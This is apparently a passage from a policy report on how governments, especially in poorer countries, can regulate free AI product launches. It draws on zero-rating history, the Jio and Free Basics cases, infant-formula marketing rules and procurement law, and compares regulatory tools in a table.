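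Authorities elsewhere have found it easier to act when a company adds AI to an already dominant product. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for putting its free AI assistant into WhatsApp. That December, it ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off the app. The authority was concerned with Meta's power in messaging, so the company's share of the chatbot market hardly mattered.

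Regulators can enforce consumer law without showing that a company dominates its market. In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over a price rise that came with the AI assistant Copilot. It alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to pay more or cancel, and hadn't told them about a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds.

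### Keeping free offers open to rivals

The Alliance for Affordable Internet, which had surveyed users of free data, published guidelines for governments in *The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2016). It recommended that governments wait for evidence of harm before stepping in, provided that the market is competitive enough and the regulator capable enough. Whatever the regulator decides, the alliance thought free services should be open to as much of the web as possible, contracts should not be exclusive, and the regulator should be able to check this. Some of the alliance's 80 members were companies with an interest in the outcome, and all members could comment on the guidelines.

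The alliance applied the same rule to public services. In South Africa, Vodacom let its own customers use official school materials without paying for data, while pupils on other networks had to pay for data to use the same materials. A ministry that offered an AI tutor through only one operator would create the same problem.

But exclusivity can help a small company. Airtel had more reason to promote Perplexity because its rivals couldn't offer the same thing. Nearly all the operators with free services in the alliance's eight countries ranked third or lower in their markets. One told the alliance that Free Basics had won it customers, mostly from its nearest competitor, and increased its data sales. This is the company's own account, but it supports a rule that applies only to dominant companies, which the alliance also accepted as an option.

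Most people the alliance surveyed would rather have a small amount of free data for any website than unlimited access to a few. The equivalent for AI would be a monthly credit that a student could spend with any approved supplier. Companies would have to compete for the student's business every month. But the government or a donor would have to pay for the credit, whereas OpenAI and Google paid for their own offers.

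Colombia did something similar in 2016, when it subsidized data and 4G phones for people on welfare. Hoskins (2019), in *Beyond ‘zero sum’*, considers this arguably the best way to help people who can't afford mobile internet. But he opposes banning free access to selected apps where no such subsidy exists. He compares such access to a temporary relief road that people can use until the government builds a proper one.

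Hoskins argues that regulators should judge these offers by local conditions, such as the cost of data, the size of the operator and the strength of local software companies. His survey of offers in 2017 found that all the plans from Colombia's large operators included free or specially priced access to chosen apps, compared with a third of prepaid plans in South Africa. In Mexico, average prices looked affordable, but a mobile subscription cost the poorest households 6.2% of their income.

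This approach is hard to turn into rules. Hoskins admits that a strong local software industry could be a reason for strictness, because the country has more to lose, or for leniency, because its companies can survive the competition. A regulator would have to decide each case and defend its decision against the operators' lawyers. TRAI banned such pricing in 2016 partly to avoid this.

### Leaving, renewing and paying

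India's phone customers could leave Jio easily because they could keep their numbers. The law could similarly require AI suppliers to let users export their chats, files and settings in a format that other products can read. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, often charge customers for moving their data out. The Indian consumer group CUTS wants them to make the same commitments in India that they have made in Britain, including waiving these fees (The Pioneer's *CUTS urges CCI, Govt to probe anti-competitive practices in cloud markets* (2026)). Companies that already do this in one country could probably do it in another at little extra cost.

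A law could also change what happens when a free period ends. ChatGPT Go costs 399 rupees a month in India, so if 1 million people who no longer wanted it forgot to cancel for two months, they would pay about 800 million rupees. India already requires a notice before automatic payments, but some people will miss it. A stricter rule would return users to the ordinary free version unless they chose to pay. Someone who forgot would then lose some features rather than money. A sudden stop could be dangerous for a clinic that relies on an AI tool to check prescriptions, so institutions need several months' notice first.

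Notifying users also helps during the free period. The Alliance for Affordable Internet cites a 2015 survey in Ghana in which 72% of people had trouble understanding how operators calculated their data charges. The alliance suggested messages after each use and independent checks of bills. Such checks might have revealed earlier that people were paying for Facebook's supposedly free service.

Regulators can also stop operators from forcing customers to buy bundles. In September 2026, India's telecom regulator, TRAI, ordered operators to sell plans with only calls and text messages, according to Hindustan Times' *Airtel, Jio, Vodafone Idea must offer voice, SMS-only plans from October 21* (2026). A similar rule could require operators to offer a plan without AI. It wouldn't achieve much if they charged nearly the same price with or without AI. TRAI gave the companies only broad guidance on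 prices.

### Schools, clinics and pilots

A free product may escape the usual purchasing rules, because governments often require competing bids only above a certain price. Suppose a company offers an education ministry a free year for 200,000 pupils and then charges $5 per pupil per year. The ministry would pay nothing in the first year but $4 million over five years. If the law counts the full five years, the ministry has to invite other bids before teachers start using the product. It could still choose the free offer, but it would know what the alternatives cost.

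Such a rule should also cover gifts that stay free, since free formula in hospitals helped sell formula in shops. A school could accept an AI product if pupils didn't need to buy anything to keep up at home and no staff member received a payment or commission. Small gifts could be exempt, so that a village school doesn't need a tender for ten subscriptions.

Pilots need rules on consent, because some recipients can't easily refuse or judge the risk. Nobody should lose food, treatment or a place in school for declining to take part. But consent isn't enough if people can't make the product safe themselves. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues suggest that formula companies could sell ready-mixed formula or include chlorine tablets where water is unclean. Before a school uses an AI tutor, the supplier might have to show that the tutor gives hints rather than answers, since ordinary chatbots have lowered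 students' exam scores.

Someone in the country should also be legally responsible for any harm. A regulator could require a foreign supplier to have a local representative and insurance, and refuse contracts that leave all the risk with the clinic. Proving that a chatbot's advice made a patient worse is much harder than proving that a drone damaged a roof, so the supplier should have to keep records that an investigator can examine. If insurance is too expensive for a small charity, a donor could pay for it or the government could cap the charity's liability.

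The government can require an independent, published evaluation for larger pilots. It could also use the previous section's questions for judging a launch as a checklist for the contract.

### What can a small regulator enforce?

The table compares these tools. A rule is not much use to a country that lacks the staff or information to apply it.

| Tool | What it targets | Record so far | Cost to recipients | What the regulator needs |
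|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing limits | Gifts and payments that distort advice | 146 countries have formula laws, but violations continue | Low if the product stays on sale | Inspectors in clinics and schools |
| Below-cost pricing law | Driving rivals out | Did not stop Jio | High, because prices rise at once | Company accounts and economists |
| Ban on different data prices for different sites | Favoring some websites | Ended Free Basics in India | High if no other free access exists | Power over mobile operators |
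| Non-exclusive contracts | Shutting rivals out | Wikipedia Zero worked this way with 97 operators | Low, though some suppliers may offer less | The contract |
| Portability | Switching costs | Indians can keep their phone numbers | Very low | Simple technical tests |
| Notice or consent before charges | Unintended payments | India requires notice, with no figures yet for AI | Low for individuals, higher for clinics | A complaints service and help from banks |
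| Purchasing rules | Dependence in schools and clinics | Untested for free AI | Some delay | Trained ministry staff |
| Published evaluation | Products that don't help | Done voluntarily in some AI trials | Delay and money | Independent researchers |

Below-cost pricing cases are the least suitable for a small regulator. Punjabi Jagran's *Google, WhatsApp ਤੋਂ OYO ਤਕ, ਕੋਈ ਨਹੀਂ ਬਚਿਆ* (2026) reports that even India's competition authority, which oversees a country of 1.4 billion people, fined companies in only 54 cases in five years. Following the advice to wait for evidence of harm also requires staff who can find that evidence and act before the market has changed.

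A small state can do more by using the powers it already has over local companies and its own budget. An education minister can refuse to sign a secret or exclusive contract. A telecom regulator can make non-exclusivity a condition of an operator's license, even if it has no power over an AI company in California. The central bank can tell banks to block automatic payments that lack the customer's consent. Officials can check compliance with all these measures by reading documents, without estimating anyone's costs. Neighboring countries could also agree on standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a supplier to play them off against one another.

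Current AI laws add little protection against market capture. The European Union's AI Act covers systems supplied free of charge and has stricter rules for uses such as grading exams and deciding school admissions, but it mainly addresses safety and basic rights. It doesn't regulate exclusive deals or what happens after a free year, and it doesn't protect a pupil in Kenya from a product that a company supplies only there. India has no general AI law, and its government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. For most free launches, the relevant rules are therefore those on telecoms, competition, consumers, data and government purchasing.

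### The case for leaving free offers alone

If the authorities had stopped Jio's free launch, millions of Indians would have waited longer for cheap data. The main complaint came from Airtel, which was losing customers to Jio. A month before dismissing that complaint, the competition commission had begun investigating Airtel, Vodafone, Idea and their lobby group for apparently trying to keep Jio out of the market. Established companies have good reason to call a cheaper rival's prices unfair, and a regulator that acts on their complaints may protect their profits.

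The evidence of harm to competition is also thin. In 2016, the Alliance for Affordable Internet found no evidence that zero-rating harmed competition, though it had little research to draw on. In AI, several rich companies are giving away similar products, and users can try them all. A strict rule might mainly hurt a future startup like Perplexity, which can't match Google's fame or existing user base and needs a generous offer to be noticed. CUTS similarly argues that, for cloud services, authorities should enforce existing competition law based on evidence rather than write detailed rules in advance that could discourage innovation.

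These are strong reasons not to forbid low prices, and they suggest that governments should be slow to bring predatory pricing cases against newcomers. They are much weaker reasons to oppose rules that require notice before charges or let customers take their data elsewhere, because a company can follow such rules and still give its product away. A supplier that would withdraw its offer rather than accept these rules must be counting on forgetful or trapped customers for part of its profit.

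Competition also doesn't make a product safe. Nestlé had about 40% of the world infant formula market at the time of the controversy, so families could often buy another brand, but they would have mixed it with the same unsafe water.
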